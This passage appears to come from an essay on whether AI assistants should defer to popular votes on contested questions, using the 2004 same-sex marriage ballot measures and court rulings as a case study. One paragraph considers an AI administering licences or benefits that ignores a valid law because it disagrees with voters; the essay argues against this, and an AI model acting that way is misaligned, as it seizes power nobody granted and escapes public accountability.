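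However, a designer in November 2004 could already have seen several of the rule's defects. The rule gave no answer for Massachusetts. August polling in Michigan showed that the ballot measure there combined a ban most voters wanted with a loss of benefits they opposed. Anyone who read the amendment procedures could have predicted that some results would outlast the majorities behind them, whichever way opinion moved. These are failures by the rule's own standard, which is to reflect what the people want.

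The alternatives to deferring to popular votes also look better in hindsight than they would have in 2004. That year, the poll rule would have opposed same-sex marriage almost everywhere, and a rule that followed existing law would have opposed it in 49 states. Only the rights-limited rule with a broad list would have supported it in the states that had voted for bans, and that rule would have given no answer in states that had not voted. A company would have had to write the list when only about three in ten Americans supported same-sex marriage. Choosing the right list would have required the kind of moral judgment that deference rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

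### Why an AI is not a judge

Opponents of the marriage rulings complained that a few unelected lawyers had decided the issue. They would have a stronger complaint against an AI company that overrode voters, because the public has some control over courts. Iowans removed three justices in 2010, the Massachusetts legislature came within five votes of sending an amendment to the people, and presidents and senators choose the judges who may overrule *Obergefell*. Judges also decide disputes between named parties and publish their reasons alongside any dissents. Nobody elects the people who train a language model, and users may not know what those people have changed. One training decision also reaches every conversation at once, whereas any error in Chief Justice Marshall's ruling was confined to Massachusetts.

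Voters could still restrain a company through laws, and users can switch to a competitor, but neither is much help to a person who does not notice that the assistant has taken a side. This is a good argument against letting an AI act on its own view of justice when it administers licences or benefits. If it ignored a valid law because it disagreed with the voters, it would be exercising power that nobody had given it, even if its view of marriage was correct.

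The argument for deferring to voters has much less force against an assistant that only talks. If a user in Ohio in 2005 had asked whether the ban was fair, and the assistant had explained why it might not be, the ban that voters passed would still have been in force. Roberts wanted citizens to settle the question by persuading one another, and an honest argument that a majority is mistaken is part of that process. The worry is that an assistant talks to millions of people, as no ordinary citizen does. That is a reason to give users the best case for each side and to say plainly which parts are matters of fact.

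Deferring to popular votes does not remove the company's influence either. An assistant that adopted the result of Ohio's 2004 vote would have told a lesbian couple in Cleveland, for years, that they should not be able to marry. The couple already knew the result, so the company would have been adding its own authority to it without having to defend the decision.
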